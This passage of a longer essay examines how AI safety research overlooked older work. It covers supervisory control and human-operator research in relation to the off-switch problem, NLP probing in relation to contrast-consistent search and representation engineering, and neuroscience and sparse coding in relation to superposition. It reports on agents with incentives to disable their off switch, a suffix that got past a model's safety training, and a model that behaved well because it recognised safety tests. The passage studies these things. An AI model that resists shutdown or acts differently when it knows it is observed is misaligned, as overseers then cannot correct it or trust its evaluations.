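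The Simplex architecture, developed by Lui Sha and colleagues in the 1990s, lets engineers use a sophisticated controller that they can't fully verify. They pair it with a simple controller that they trust and work out the set of states from which the simple controller can keep the system safe. A monitor switches to the simple controller before the system leaves that set. Sha's example was the Boeing 777, whose secondary flight controller relied on the proven control laws of the 747.

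Orseau and Armstrong's set-up closely resembles this. Their rule for when an interruption should start corresponds to the monitor, and the policy the robot follows during the interruption corresponds to the simple controller. In one of their examples, a robot is automatically interrupted when it reaches the verge of a cliff. Sha's work addresses a question they leave open, which is how early to interrupt, since a fast robot may already be impossible to save when it reaches the edge. Orseau and Armstrong showed how repeated interruptions affect what a learning controller learns, which the Simplex architecture was not designed to do.

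Supervisory control theory also does not cover the off-switch problem. In that theory, engineers decide in advance which events the supervisor can disable, and the plant (the system being controlled) neither models its operator nor gains anything by staying on. In the Off-Switch Game, the robot chooses whether to leave the human able to stop it.

Ramadge and Wonham's model could include "the robot disables its switch" as an uncontrollable event that leads to unacceptable behaviour. The controllability condition would then require the supervisor to keep the robot out of every state in which that event is possible. This approach has the advantage of not depending on the robot's goals, because the theory covers everything the robot can do, with or without a reason. But it requires a complete list of possible events. Engineers would have to defend the list's completeness in a safety case (a structured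 argument that a system is safe enough to use), and nobody has such a list for a very capable AI.

For much the same reason, Soares and colleagues rejected restraint as the main strategy. They thought an agent smarter than people might get past limits that had seemed solid, so they wanted to build one that never had an incentive to try. This is a good argument for going beyond supervisory control, but it doesn't explain why they didn't cite the research on it.

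### The person at the switch

In a 1978 report on remotely operated undersea vehicles, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank listed ten levels of automation. At the lowest, the human does everything, and at the highest, the computer decides what to do and whether to tell anyone. At level five, the computer selects an action and carries it out if the human approves. At level six, it tells the human about the action in time for her to stop it, and carries it out unless she does.

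Waiting in the Off-Switch Game is level five, where the robot needs the human's approval to act. At level six her silence counts as consent, which matters if she isn't paying attention. In the earlier example, if she never objects at level six, the robot's expected value is 2, the same as if it had acted at once.

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained why attention and skill can't be taken for granted. She was writing about industrial plants where a computer runs the process and a person takes over if something goes wrong. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new setting, while a novice makes it swing back and forth around the target. But skills fade without use, so an expert who has only been monitoring the process may have become a novice again. When the operator has to take over, something unusual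 has probably happened, and the job needs more skill than normal.

Monitoring is also difficult. Bainbridge cites experiments from around 1950 showing that even highly motivated people can't keep watching for a rare event beyond about half an hour. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Operators who controlled a process by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for its current state. Someone who takes over suddenly has to make decisions without that knowledge.

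Bainbridge also pointed out that companies install a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, and then ask the operator to check its decisions. In the Off-Switch Game, this corresponds to the bottom row of the table, where the robot is right 99% of the time and the human must be right even more often for the robot to gain by waiting.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues allow for human error, but they make the convenient assumption that worse mistakes are less likely. In their model the human allows an action of value *U* with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*U*/β)), where β measures how unreliable she is. If β is 5, she wrongly allows an action worth −1 about 45% of the time, but one worth −10 only 12% of the time. Bainbridge gives reasons to expect the opposite in an automated plant, with more mistakes when the stakes are higher, because the most serious events are often rare, unfamiliar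 and urgent. A charge of thin citation should rest on specific findings like this one, which would have changed the model.

The human's error rate also depends on how good the machine is. In an invented example, a robot improves so that its proposals are right 90% of the time instead of 60%. The human has less to correct and gets out of practice, so her error rate rises from 5% to 15%. At first, waiting is worth 5.5 and acting is worth 2. Later, waiting is worth 7.5 and acting is worth 8, so the robot no longer has an incentive to wait, although its goal hasn't changed. If it really is right 90% of the time, acting alone is the better choice. But if it is overconfident, the human loses the chance to correct it when it needs correcting.

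Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them regular practice on a simulator. Where shutdown is simple and cheap, she recommended making it automatic. If a failure would develop within seconds, the plant needs a reliable automatic response, and if engineers can't provide one and failure would be unacceptable, she thought they shouldn't build the plant. An aircraft in flight can't just stop, so somebody or something has to stabilise it. Soares and colleagues ran into a similar difficulty in defining shutdown for an AI running a construction site, where halting heavy machinery at once could endanger people nearby.

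### Who cites whom

None of the three founding safety papers cites supervisory control or research on human operators. *Corrigibility* (Soares and colleagues) has 8 references, *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues) 13 and *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong) 20. Two of the papers do cite work from outside their field. *Corrigibility* cites Bird and Layzell's evolved radio, and *The Off-Switch Game* cites Kerr and two economists on the principal–agent problem. The human-supervision literature also had a familiar name. *Safely Interruptible Agents* begins with an agent operating "under human supervision", and Sheridan had published a book with "human supervisory control" in its title.

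Research on the off-switch problem mostly did not reinvent this older work. Neither Ramadge and Wonham's theorem nor the Simplex architecture shows how to remove an agent's incentive to keep running, and the operators Bainbridge wrote about supervised plants that had no such incentive. But the safety papers would have been better if they had drawn on Bainbridge's work.

More recent work has begun to bring the fields together. *Out of Control* (2025) argues that alignment research lacks the formal methods it needs to compare results and combine techniques, and that control theory could supply them. One of its proposals is to model how AI agents interact with human overseers using dynamic game theory. It is a position paper, so its value will depend on whether anyone carries out the research it proposes. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), a philosophical account of overseeing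 AI agents, cites Sheridan and Verplank's report and two of Sheridan's later works on supervisory control.

Researchers have extended the Off-Switch Game with less idealized models of the human. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends it to arbitrary beliefs and other kinds of irrationality. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the robot estimates the human's preferences from information she sends. If her rationality is limited, the robot leaves its off switch working only if it is uncertain about her preferences. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) adds explicit shutdown instructions, which the robot should neither block nor bring about, and requires preferences about shutdown to be independent of preferences about the task.

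The signalling-game paper ends by proposing a version with many rounds. That version would be a good place to introduce Bainbridge's operator, whose skill fades between interventions.

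## Reading a language model's internals, and the NLP research that came first

A person supervising a language model normally sees only what it writes. Safety researchers also want to read its activations, because a model might write something false even when its activations contain the information that the statement is false. NLP researchers began reading activations earlier, in 2016, mostly to study grammar, which is why they complain that safety researchers are reinventing their work.

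### What a probe can show

The score that a linear probe computes from activations *h* becomes a probability when researchers apply the function σ:

*p* = σ(*w · h* + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)).

If *h* is (2, −1), *w* is (1, 0.5) and *b* is −0.5, then *w · h* + *b* is 1 and the probe gives a probability of about 0.73.

NLP researchers soon found that a probe's high accuracy could be misleading. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, many early methods appeared to extract more information from random word vectors than from trained ones. A probe with enough parameters can learn a task by itself, in which case its accuracy reveals little about the network.

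In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check called a control task. Suppose a probe has to name the part of speech of each word in a sentence. For the control task, the researcher gives every distinct word a random label, so that "dog" is always a 3 and "run" always a 1, and trains the same kind of probe to predict these labels. No network has any reason to represent them, so the probe can succeed only by memorising which word has which label. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. Here are two invented probes:

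| Probe | Part of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 95% | 70% | 25 points |
| Larger, nonlinear | 97% | 92% | 5 points |

The larger probe scores higher, but most of its score may come from memorising words, so the linear probe is better evidence that the network represents parts of speech.

In a 2022 review of the criticisms of probes, Belinkov discussed missing baselines and a problem that no baseline can fix. The network may hold information it never uses. Suppose one activation records tense, another records whether the subject is plural, and only the second affects whether the network outputs "is" or "are". A probe can read tense perfectly from the first activation, yet setting that activation to zero doesn't change the network's output. Yanai Elazar and colleagues had already tested for this in 2021 by removing a property from the activations and measuring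 how much the network's predictions worsened. They found that a probe's accuracy on a property was a poor guide to how much the network relied on it.

### Swapping activations between inputs

Activation patching also tests whether a network uses the information it holds. A researcher runs the network on two inputs, copies some activations from the first run into the second, and checks whether the second output moves towards the first. For example, the first prompt might be a question about where the Colosseum is, and the second about where the Louvre is. Suppose a score for preferring "Rome" to "Paris" is +4 on the first prompt and −4 on the second. If copying one layer's activations raises the second score to +2, the copying has closed (2 + 4)/(4 + 4), or 75%, of the gap between the two scores.

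Saphra and Wiegreffe credit the technique's first uses in neural networks to two papers from 2020. Jesse Vig and colleagues looked for the parts of a language model that link words like "nurse" to "she". Atticus Geiger and colleagues studied a network that judges whether one sentence follows from another, and tested whether it computes the intermediate steps that a logical account of the task predicts. But in a popular 2022 guide, Neel Nanda, a leading researcher in mechanistic interpretability, attributed the technique to a paper published that year on editing facts in language models. Belinkov co-wrote both that paper and Vig's, so the guide's readers could have found the earlier work through Belinkov's other papers.

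### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, wanted to find what a model represents as true without giving the probe any correct answers. People can't supply answers to questions they can't judge, and a model trained for their approval may learn to write whatever looks true to them.

Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), turns each yes-or-no question into two statements, one with the answer "Yes" and one with "No". It then fits a linear probe that gives each statement a probability of being true, *p*⁺ for "Yes" and *p*⁻ for "No", by minimising the average of

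*L* = [*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + [min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)]².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second term stops the probe from assigning a probability of one half to everything.

| *p*⁺ | *p*⁻ | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

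The last two rows show that the loss is the same if the probe swaps true and false. The probe sorts statements into two groups, and somebody still has to decide which group is the true one. Burns and colleagues chose whichever way round scored better on the test questions, though they also described a way to decide without labels.

CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across five models and ten datasets. Asking the models directly, with a correction for bias towards one answer, gave 67.2%. An ordinary probe trained on the correct answers reached 83.7%.

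Burns and colleagues also put a series of absurd answers before each question, such as that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. One model's direct answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9% correct, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. A series of correct answers had a similar effect, so the extra text may have confused the model rather than led it to give answers that it internally represented as false.

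Stephen Casper called the approach promising but complained that the paper ignored the literature on probes. He preferred the name "contrastive probing" and pointed to a 2021 paper that had already used a probe without supervision. He also thought "self-supervised" was more accurate than "unsupervised", because somebody has to construct the pairs of statements.

Burns and colleagues' reference list supports Casper's main charge. They call their classifier a probe but cite no research on probing. The closest work they cite is a 2016 paper on gender bias in word vectors, which they describe as similar in spirit to one variant of their method. Isolation from NLP can't fully explain the omission, because one of the four authors, Dan Klein, is an NLP professor at Berkeley.

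Control tasks would have made little difference to the results, since CCS is trained without labels and so can't memorise random ones. Running CCS on an untrained network would have been more informative. Some of the datasets involve classifying reviews as positive or negative, and a probe might be able to do that from the words of the review, even after they have passed through an untrained network.

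The biggest gap is the lack of a test of whether the model uses the information the probe detects. Burns and colleagues do ask in what sense CCS has found truth, and they show that a probe fitted to one kind of question often works on another, which is good evidence that the result isn't a quirk of one dataset. But they don't alter the direction they found to see whether the model's answers change, so the results show only that information about the right answers can be read from the model's internals.

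The loss also doesn't measure truth. A probe that only detects the word "Yes" gives *p*⁺ = 1 and *p*⁻ = 0 every time, so its loss is zero, although it is right only half the time on a balanced set of questions. Burns and colleagues anticipated this and removed the difference by subtracting the "Yes" statements' average activation from each "Yes" statement, and likewise for the "No" statements. A probe that detects whether most people would agree with a statement would be harder to exclude. Its loss could also be zero, and it would be wrong wherever most people share a misconception.

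*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) raises the same concern, that once the "Yes"/"No" difference is removed, the next most prominent feature may not be knowledge. It describes CCS as training a linear probe and cites a 2016 paper on such probes by Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) also cites Alain and Bengio, so later papers on CCS soon supplied the missing citation.

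### Representation engineering

Burns and colleagues also tried a simpler method. They took the difference between the activations for the two statements in each pair, found the direction along which these differences varied most, and used it as the probe. It was right 70.1% of the time, almost as often as CCS, so most of the benefit seems to come from the pairs rather than the loss.

In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) applied much the same idea to many more concepts, including honesty, harmfulness and emotion. To find a direction for honesty, they gave the model pairs of prompts that differed mainly in whether they included an instruction to be honest, recorded the activations and took the main direction of the differences, *v*. The product *h · v* then scores a new passage for honesty, based on the model's activations, *h*. The method usually needs 5 to 128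 examples. On a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, three versions of the LLaMA-2 chat model averaged 32.3% with the standard scoring method, and reading a direction for truthfulness raised this to between 57% and 61%.

They also add such directions to a model's activations, or subtract them, to change what the model does. In one experiment, a string of odd characters placed after harmful requests got past a model's safety training, and it refused only 16% of those requests. When Zou and colleagues amplified the model's response to harmfulness, it refused 83% of them. The share of harmless requests it followed fell from 98% to 92%.

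This paper prompted Belinkov's complaint about five years of missed work. Its first version doesn't cite his review, Alain and Bengio, Hewitt and Liang, or Elazar and colleagues. Its account of earlier research goes from word vectors and image networks to recent work on large language models, leaving out most of the years in which NLP researchers developed probes. But Zou and colleagues do cite some NLP research, including two papers that Belinkov co-wrote on editing facts, several on erasing concepts from activations, and one by Andreas, who had made the joke about reinventing probes.

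Despite the omission, they distinguish between information that can be read from a model's activity and information the model uses. They warn that their reading method shows only a correlation, and they list three stronger kinds of experiment: manipulating the activity, removing it to see whether performance falls, and removing it and then restoring it. They compare the last two to lesion studies in neuroscience and rescue experiments in genetics. Elazar and colleagues had already carried out removal experiments on language models, so the NLP researchers lost credit, but the paper still had the right standard of evidence. Most of its experiments measure correlation or manipulate activity.

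A stronger comparison with ordinary probes would have made more difference. In *On Scott Alexander's description of Representation Engineering*, the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objected to the blogger's enthusiastic account of the paper. He argued that the method for reading a model's activations should naturally be compared with an ordinary linear probe, and that the probe seemed to work just as well in the one experiment that compared them. He doubted that avoiding labels helped much, since someone still has to build a dataset that varies mainly in the chosen concept. He credited the paper with a clear framework and with combining reading and control in one method.

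Zou replied to a similar criticism in a forum discussion. He accepted that his method was related to probing but thought equating them was an oversimplification. He wrote that his method often needs no labels, and that ordinary probes often generalise badly and are ineffective for controlling a model. The point about control is his better argument, because a direction that separates two sets of examples need not change the model's behaviour. Another participant suggested "unsupervised probing" as a clearer name.

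The name "representation engineering" affected how papers classify probes. Zou treats probes, the older method, as one technique within representation engineering. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists probing among earlier approaches and presents representation engineering as a different one. A newcomer who relied on the survey could easily miss that the criticisms of probes also apply to reading a concept from a direction.

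### Causal scrubbing and causal abstraction

In 2022, Redwood Research published causal scrubbing, a method for testing explanations of how a network works. Geiger and colleagues had been developing a similar test since 2020. Their test is based on causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple causal model faithfully summarises a more detailed one.

Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher thinks a certain group of activations stores the sum of the first two. For the input 1, 2, 4, that group should store 3, and the network should output 7.

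- **Geiger's test** copies in the group's activations from an input with a different partial sum, such as 3, 5, 1. If the explanation is right, the group now stores 8 and the network should answer 8 + 4 = 12.
- **Causal scrubbing** copies in activations from an input with the same partial sum, such as 0, 3, 9. The network should still answer 7.

The second swap would leave the answer at 7 even if the network didn't use those activations. Causal scrubbing therefore also takes the activations that are irrelevant according to the explanation and replaces them with ones from other inputs, so that the network can't use them to get the answer. It then measures how much of the network's performance remains after all these replacements.

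A researcher with such an explanation in 2022 could have used Geiger's test unchanged, so causal scrubbing comes closer to duplicating older work than CCS or representation engineering does. The tests still differ, since Geiger's requires a predicted change and causal scrubbing requires that performance be preserved. The charge of non-citation is also weaker, because it came from a commenter on Casper's post who thought safety researchers weren't engaging deeply with Geiger's work but admitted not having looked closely.

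Casper thought causal scrubbing was exciting but saw a danger in using it to search for explanations by removing the parts a network doesn't need. A 2020 paper had shown that researchers could get a network with random weights to perform a task just by deleting some of its connections. So a part that performs a task in isolation may not be what performs it in the whole network. Repeating the search on an untrained network would help researchers detect this problem, much as random word vectors helped them detect unreliable probes.

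### How two communities formed

Saphra and Wiegreffe trace the split to computer vision. Chris Olah introduced the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020, while at OpenAI, to distinguish his study of the connections between neurons from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a network's decision. His approach was new in computer vision, but when he and his colleagues turned to language models in 2021, NLP researchers already had similar aims. They had held a popular workshop on interpretability since 2018, and their main conference had added a track on the subject in 2020.

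Many newcomers then joined from outside NLP, and some from outside machine learning, often because they feared advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. They mostly published on the forums, where few NLP researchers saw their work. Saphra and Wiegreffe found that popular tutorials and guides often began their account of the literature in 2021 or 2022. A student who learned from one of these would have unknowingly missed control tasks, the removal experiments and the first uses of activation patching.

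"Mechanistic" has since acquired four meanings, which Saphra and Wiegreffe set out as follows.

| Sense | What counts as mechanistic |
|---|---|
| Narrow technical | Research that explains a network through causal mechanisms inside it |
| Broad technical | Any research that describes a network's internals |
| Narrow cultural | Any research from the mechanistic interpretability community |
| Broad cultural | Any interpretability research, especially on language models |

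Vig's 2020 experiments meet the strictest technical definition of "mechanistic", but not the narrow cultural one, because their authors belonged to the older NLP community. Nanda's guide said the field "feels distinct", with its own culture and taste in research. It classed activation patching as mechanistic, but not the fact-editing paper it credited with the technique. Saphra and Wiegreffe conclude that "mechanistic" often describes who did the research rather than how they did it.

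The complaints became public after the newcomers started submitting papers to academic conferences, because NLP researchers then began reading them. Besides the remarks by Andreas, Belinkov, Artzi and Davidson, Michael Saxon complained about people who study language models without engaging with NLP conference papers, and Shauli Ravfogel said that one result had already been published. Belinkov also tried to bring the groups together by inviting the newcomers to submit to NLP venues. Nanda conceded at a 2023 panel that the newcomers had made little effort to do so. One obstacle was a rule at the main NLP conferences, since dropped, that restricted authors from posting drafts publicly around the time of submission.

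Saphra and Wiegreffe belong to the older community, but they credit the newcomers with much of the field's popularity and value the energy and opportunities that came with them. Charities had given millions of dollars in grants, and students were eager to join. Some of the newcomers' findings were also new. Earlier researchers had described what is done by single attention heads, the components that move information between words. Olah's colleagues showed how heads work together to continue a repeated pattern, so that a model given "ABABA" predicts "B".

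The two literatures have since moved closer together. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, say that researchers now often classify probing as mechanistic, although it existed long before the label. They believe the dispute led both sides to re-examine their methods. Their retelling is sympathetic, but it describes the two communities as united by the goal of AI safety, which can make the older field look like a branch of the newer one. For this description they cite Saphra and Wiegreffe, who had presented safety as what set the newcomers apart.

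### A return to simple methods

Recent comparisons have often favoured the older tools. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda explained why his team at Google DeepMind had stopped aiming for a near-complete account of how networks work. The team had spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite activations as combinations of a few features. For the first half of the year it judged them by how well they reconstructed the activations, and Nanda felt he had learned little. The team then tested them on practical tasks. The autoencoders were good at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of, but linear probes and steering vectors did better when the researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change.

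A steering vector is a direction that a researcher adds to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Nanda's favourite example comes from Anthropic. Researchers there found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 seemed perfectly behaved in safety tests because it often recognised them as tests. They took the difference between its activations on prompts about being tested and on prompts about talking to a real user, and subtracted that difference from the model's activations. The model then seemed to stop treating the tests as tests, which let the researchers measure its behaviour again. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace steering vectors partly to NLP research from 2013 on arithmetic with word vectors, in which subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives roughly "queen".

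Nanda's team now chooses a measurable task that stands in for a safety goal, and spends about two weeks on a new idea before looking for a way to test it. Nanda also insists on comparisons with simple methods. Critics of probes asked for something similar in 2019, although he presents it as a lesson from his team's experience.

Stanford researchers had reached a similar result with AxBench, a set of tests on which simple methods beat sparse autoencoders at steering language models. A later paper disputes this, reporting that sparse autoencoders can do better, so the ranking may depend on how researchers build and choose the features. Christopher Potts, one of the Stanford group, discussed the dispute in *Methodological disaster zone*, his notes to a comic song about interpretability that he posted in June 2026. He recalls that most negative evaluations of sparse autoencoders carried little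 weight until influential insiders began to criticise the method, and that opinion then changed abruptly. Potts worked on both AxBench and causal abstraction, so he has a stake in this. If he is right, citing the older work more fully would not have been enough, because researchers also discounted new evidence when it came from outside their circle.

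## Superposition: new results or new names?

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because of a problem the safety community calls superposition. In his forum post criticising contrast-consistent search, Casper complained that other machine-learning researchers had been studying this problem for years under the name "entanglement". The main accusation here is renaming, so it matters whether the two words mean the same thing.

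Many neurons in neural networks are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, which makes it harder to understand a network neuron by neuron. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in an image-recognition network that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes one in a small language model that is active for academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

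*Zoom In* describes an image network in which one layer had a neuron that detected cars, but the next layer spread the car signal over several neurons that mainly detected dogs. Olah and colleagues called this superposition. They suggested that it saves neurons, because later layers can still tell cars from dogs as long as the two don't appear together.

### Three features in two dimensions

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) made the term "superposition" more exact. A feature is a property of the input, such as the presence of a car, and a network often represents it as a direction in its activation space. Superposition occurs when a network represents more features this way than that space has dimensions.

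Suppose a layer has only two neurons but has to record three features. It can give them directions 120° apart:

car = (1, 0)

dog = (−0.5, 0.87)

tree = (−0.5, −0.87).

A later layer can score each feature by taking the dot product of the activations with that feature's direction. The dot product of any two of these directions is −0.5, so a car on its own gives a score of 1 for "car" and −0.5 for each of the other features. These unwanted scores are called interference. Many networks apply a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, and here it removes the interference completely.

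| Features present | Scores for car, dog, tree | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Car and dog | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When two features are present together, each comes out at half strength, and when all three are present, they cancel out. The arrangement therefore works well only if the features are sparse, meaning that each is usually absent. If each feature is independently present in 1% of inputs, only about 1% of the inputs that contain any feature contain more than one. If each is present in half of all inputs, the figure is 57%.

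Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress artificial features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct them. When a network had two dimensions for five features and all five were usually present, it kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Networks could also calculate with features in superposition. Computing the absolute value of one feature normally takes two neurons, so 40 neurons can handle 20 features. Given 100 sufficiently sparse features, a network with 40 neurons learned to handle more than 20 by sharing neurons, though this caused some errors.

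### Casper's list of precursors

Casper's history begins with the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe, who in 1989 compared ways a group of neurons can represent objects. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, goes through Thorpe's examples, which use four shapes in four colours. A "local" code has one neuron for each of the 16 combinations. Another code has four neurons for shape and four for colour. The densest code uses only four neurons, because four on-or-off neurons can form 16 patterns.

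Casper is right that Thorpe had described representing more things than there are neurons. But the densest code can represent only one object at a time. If 0011 means a red circle and 0101 a blue square, showing both would give 0111, which already means something else. Elhage and colleagues consider their attention to how often features occur together a notable difference from the neuroscience they had read. Thorpe's "semi-distributed" code is a closer match to superposition. In it, neurons A and B together mean green, and D and E together mean square, so the network can combine any colour with any shape while sharing neurons among the colours and among the shapes.

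Olah said he wasn't claiming this analysis was new, and he asked readers to send him earlier work. Adopting the older terms wouldn't have been simple, since neuroscientists disagreed about them. Spratling (2005), in *Local versus distributed*, said the words "local" and "distributed" are easy to misinterpret and describe poorly how neurons encode information.

Casper's closest precursor comes from NLP. Language software often represents a word as a word vector, a list of numbers derived from the words that tend to appear near it. "Tie" has several senses but only one vector. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, argued that this vector is roughly a weighted average of the vectors its senses would have had separately. The weights depend on how often each sense occurs. If 60% of the ties in a collection of texts are clothing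 and 40% are drawn matches, then

*v*(tie) ≈ 0.6 *v*(clothing) + 0.4 *v*(draw).

To test this, they picked pairs of words at random, replaced both words in each pair with a single ambiguous made-up word, and compared that word's vector with the prediction. With 1,000 pairs and a standard type of word vector, the average cosine similarity was 0.91, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. With 30,000 pairs, it fell to 0.77.

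Arora and colleagues wrote that the senses lie "in linear superposition", in the ordinary mathematical sense of a sum, which doesn't require more features than dimensions. But they also broke down the whole vocabulary into about 2,000 shared "atoms of discourse", such as a clothing topic, with only a few atoms per word. Word vectors usually have a few hundred dimensions, so this is superposition in the safety researchers' sense too. One difference is that a word vector always mixes the same senses in the same proportions, while the features active in a network change with each input.

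The original version of *Toy Models of Superposition* has 57 references, which include Thorpe but not Arora. In it, Elhage and colleagues acknowledged that superposition "isn't a novel idea" but said they knew of no unambiguous demonstration in neural networks. Arora and colleagues' experiment with made-up words comes close to being one, at least for word vectors. Elhage and colleagues corrected the omission in a revised web version, where they name Arora and colleagues' work as the earliest reference they know of to superposition in artificial neural networks.

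Casper could have begun with older work. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), which Casper co-authored, traces the idea that representations need not align with single neurons to a 1981 paper by Geoffrey Hinton. It also cites neuroscientists who found polysemantic neurons in brains from 2007 onwards.

### Entanglement

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues popularised the goal of disentanglement in a paper that first appeared in 2012. They wanted representations that "disentangle the factors of variation", meaning the separate causes of differences between inputs. Photographs of a chair, for example, might differ because someone rotated the chair or changed the lighting. Researchers in this field often train a model that generates images and try to make each dimension of its internal representation control one factor.

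Suppose a network stores the rotation *r* and the brightness *b* in two neurons, as *r* + *b* and *r* − *b*. The representation is entangled, and both neurons are polysemantic. But there is no superposition, because there are only two features in two dimensions. Half the sum of the neurons' values gives *r* and half the difference gives *b*, with no interference. No such calculation can recover the car, dog and tree exactly in every case, because two numbers can't hold three independent ones.

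Equating the terms, as Casper does, therefore works fairly well for polysemantic neurons. *Zoom In* itself describes the search for a way to resolve such neurons as "essentially the problem studied in the literature of disentangling representations". Casper notes that it gives no citation for this. Readers can search for that literature by name, but citing a survey would have helped them more.

Superposition differs from the problem that disentanglement research usually studies. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity*, a forum post, argues that this research almost always assumes a few important factors, usually far fewer than the network's dimensions, so its methods solve only the easier case, where features are mixed together but the network has enough dimensions for all of them. The post is based on what its author calls a shallow dive into that literature, but Elhage and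 colleagues describe the field's assumptions in much the same way. They suggest that superposition may be one reason disentanglement is so difficult. Their original paper has a section on disentanglement, which cites Bengio and three methods for disentangling representations without labels.

### Sparse coding and compressed sensing

If a network does use superposition, researchers need a way to find its features, and here the newer work relies most heavily on older mathematics. In 1997 Bruno Olshausen and David Field asked whether the brain's visual cortex represents images by sparse coding, in which each image is a combination of a few elements from a large set. Arora and colleagues used sparse coding to find their atoms. They credited Olshausen and Field, as well as Manaal Faruqui and colleagues, who had applied it to word vectors in 2015.

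The car, dog and tree example shows why sparsity helps. When a car and a dog are present, the activations are (0.5, 0.87). Adding the three directions in amounts 1, 1 and 0 gives these activations, but so does adding them in amounts 2, 2 and 1, because equal amounts of all three cancel out. Sparse coding selects the amounts with the smaller total, 1, 1 and 0, which are correct. The ReLU had given the car and the dog half that strength. Sparse coding still fails when all three objects are present, because the activations are then zero.

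Sparse coding normally searches for the best amounts separately for each input. A sparse autoencoder trains a small network to estimate them in one step. From activations *h* it calculates

*f* = ReLU(*W*₁*h* + *b*),

reconstructs the activations as *W*₂*f*, and adjusts its weights to reduce

|*h* − *W*₂*f*|² + λ Σ *f*ᵢ.

The number λ sets how strongly training favours small totals. The columns of *W*₂ are the feature directions, which researchers call a dictionary. Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity* used this method to split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. Estimating instead of searching is useful engineering, but Arora and colleagues had already solved the same underlying problem for word vectors.

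The safety researchers acknowledged this. Elhage and colleagues called finding the features "a relatively standard *sparse coding* problem" and cited Olshausen and Field. They also used a theorem from compressed sensing, the study of when a sparse vector can be recovered from fewer measurements than it has entries. The theorem implies that, under certain conditions, if each of *n* features is present with probability *p*, a network needs a number of neurons at least proportional to −*np* log *p*. For a fixed *p*, the number of features that fit can grow at most in proportion to the number of neurons. Making features ten times rarer, from 1 input in 100 to 1 in 1,000, raises the limit by a factor of about 6.7. Elhage and colleagues discussed their results with Piotr Indyk, one of the four people who published the theorem.

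Later work was less thorough at first. A commenter on *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Directions*, a 2023 forum post announcing a paper, pointed out that the paper had no related-work section and that most citations in its introduction were to other safety teams. The commenter listed seven papers to read. One of the researchers replied that he had searched the literature on sparse coding, but that the list revealed "a big hole in my knowledge", and promised to add more background. The seven papers are mostly about training networks to be sparse in the first place, so they aren't evidence that anyone had already done the same work.

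### Weaknesses noticed late

Early results from sparse autoencoders caused much optimism. *Towards Monosemanticity* was announced with the claim that the next main obstacle to interpreting large language models was engineering rather than science. Simpler methods have since often done better in practical tests (see the previous section), though sparse autoencoders remain useful for exploration.

One critic on the forums later called the failure of dictionary methods unsurprising and asked why the community had taken so long to notice. The critic recommended reading more widely, including a 2017 paper by Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording, who had tried neuroscience methods on a microprocessor. That paper is a good general warning, but it doesn't cover sparse autoencoders specifically. Safety researchers had also published some of the weaknesses of sparse autoencoders from the start. In 2022 Elhage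 and colleagues warned that nobody would know how many features to look for, and that a large model might need a dictionary a thousand times larger than its layers. Potts recalled that negative evaluations carried little weight until insiders joined in, which is better support for the critic.

The binding problem is a more specific example of what older work could have taught. A code with separate neurons for colours and shapes activates "red", "blue", "triangle" and "square" both for a red triangle beside a blue square and for a blue triangle beside a red square. Neuroscientists had studied how brains keep track of which properties belong together, and Elhage and colleagues mention the problem in a footnote but set it aside. *Relational Composition* (2024) argues that interpretability researchers should draw on the many existing ideas about it. For example, a network might link properties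 using "ID vectors", which work like labels and have no meaning of their own. A sparse autoencoder could list such a label as a feature, and researchers would then look for a concept that doesn't exist.

### The cost of the new words

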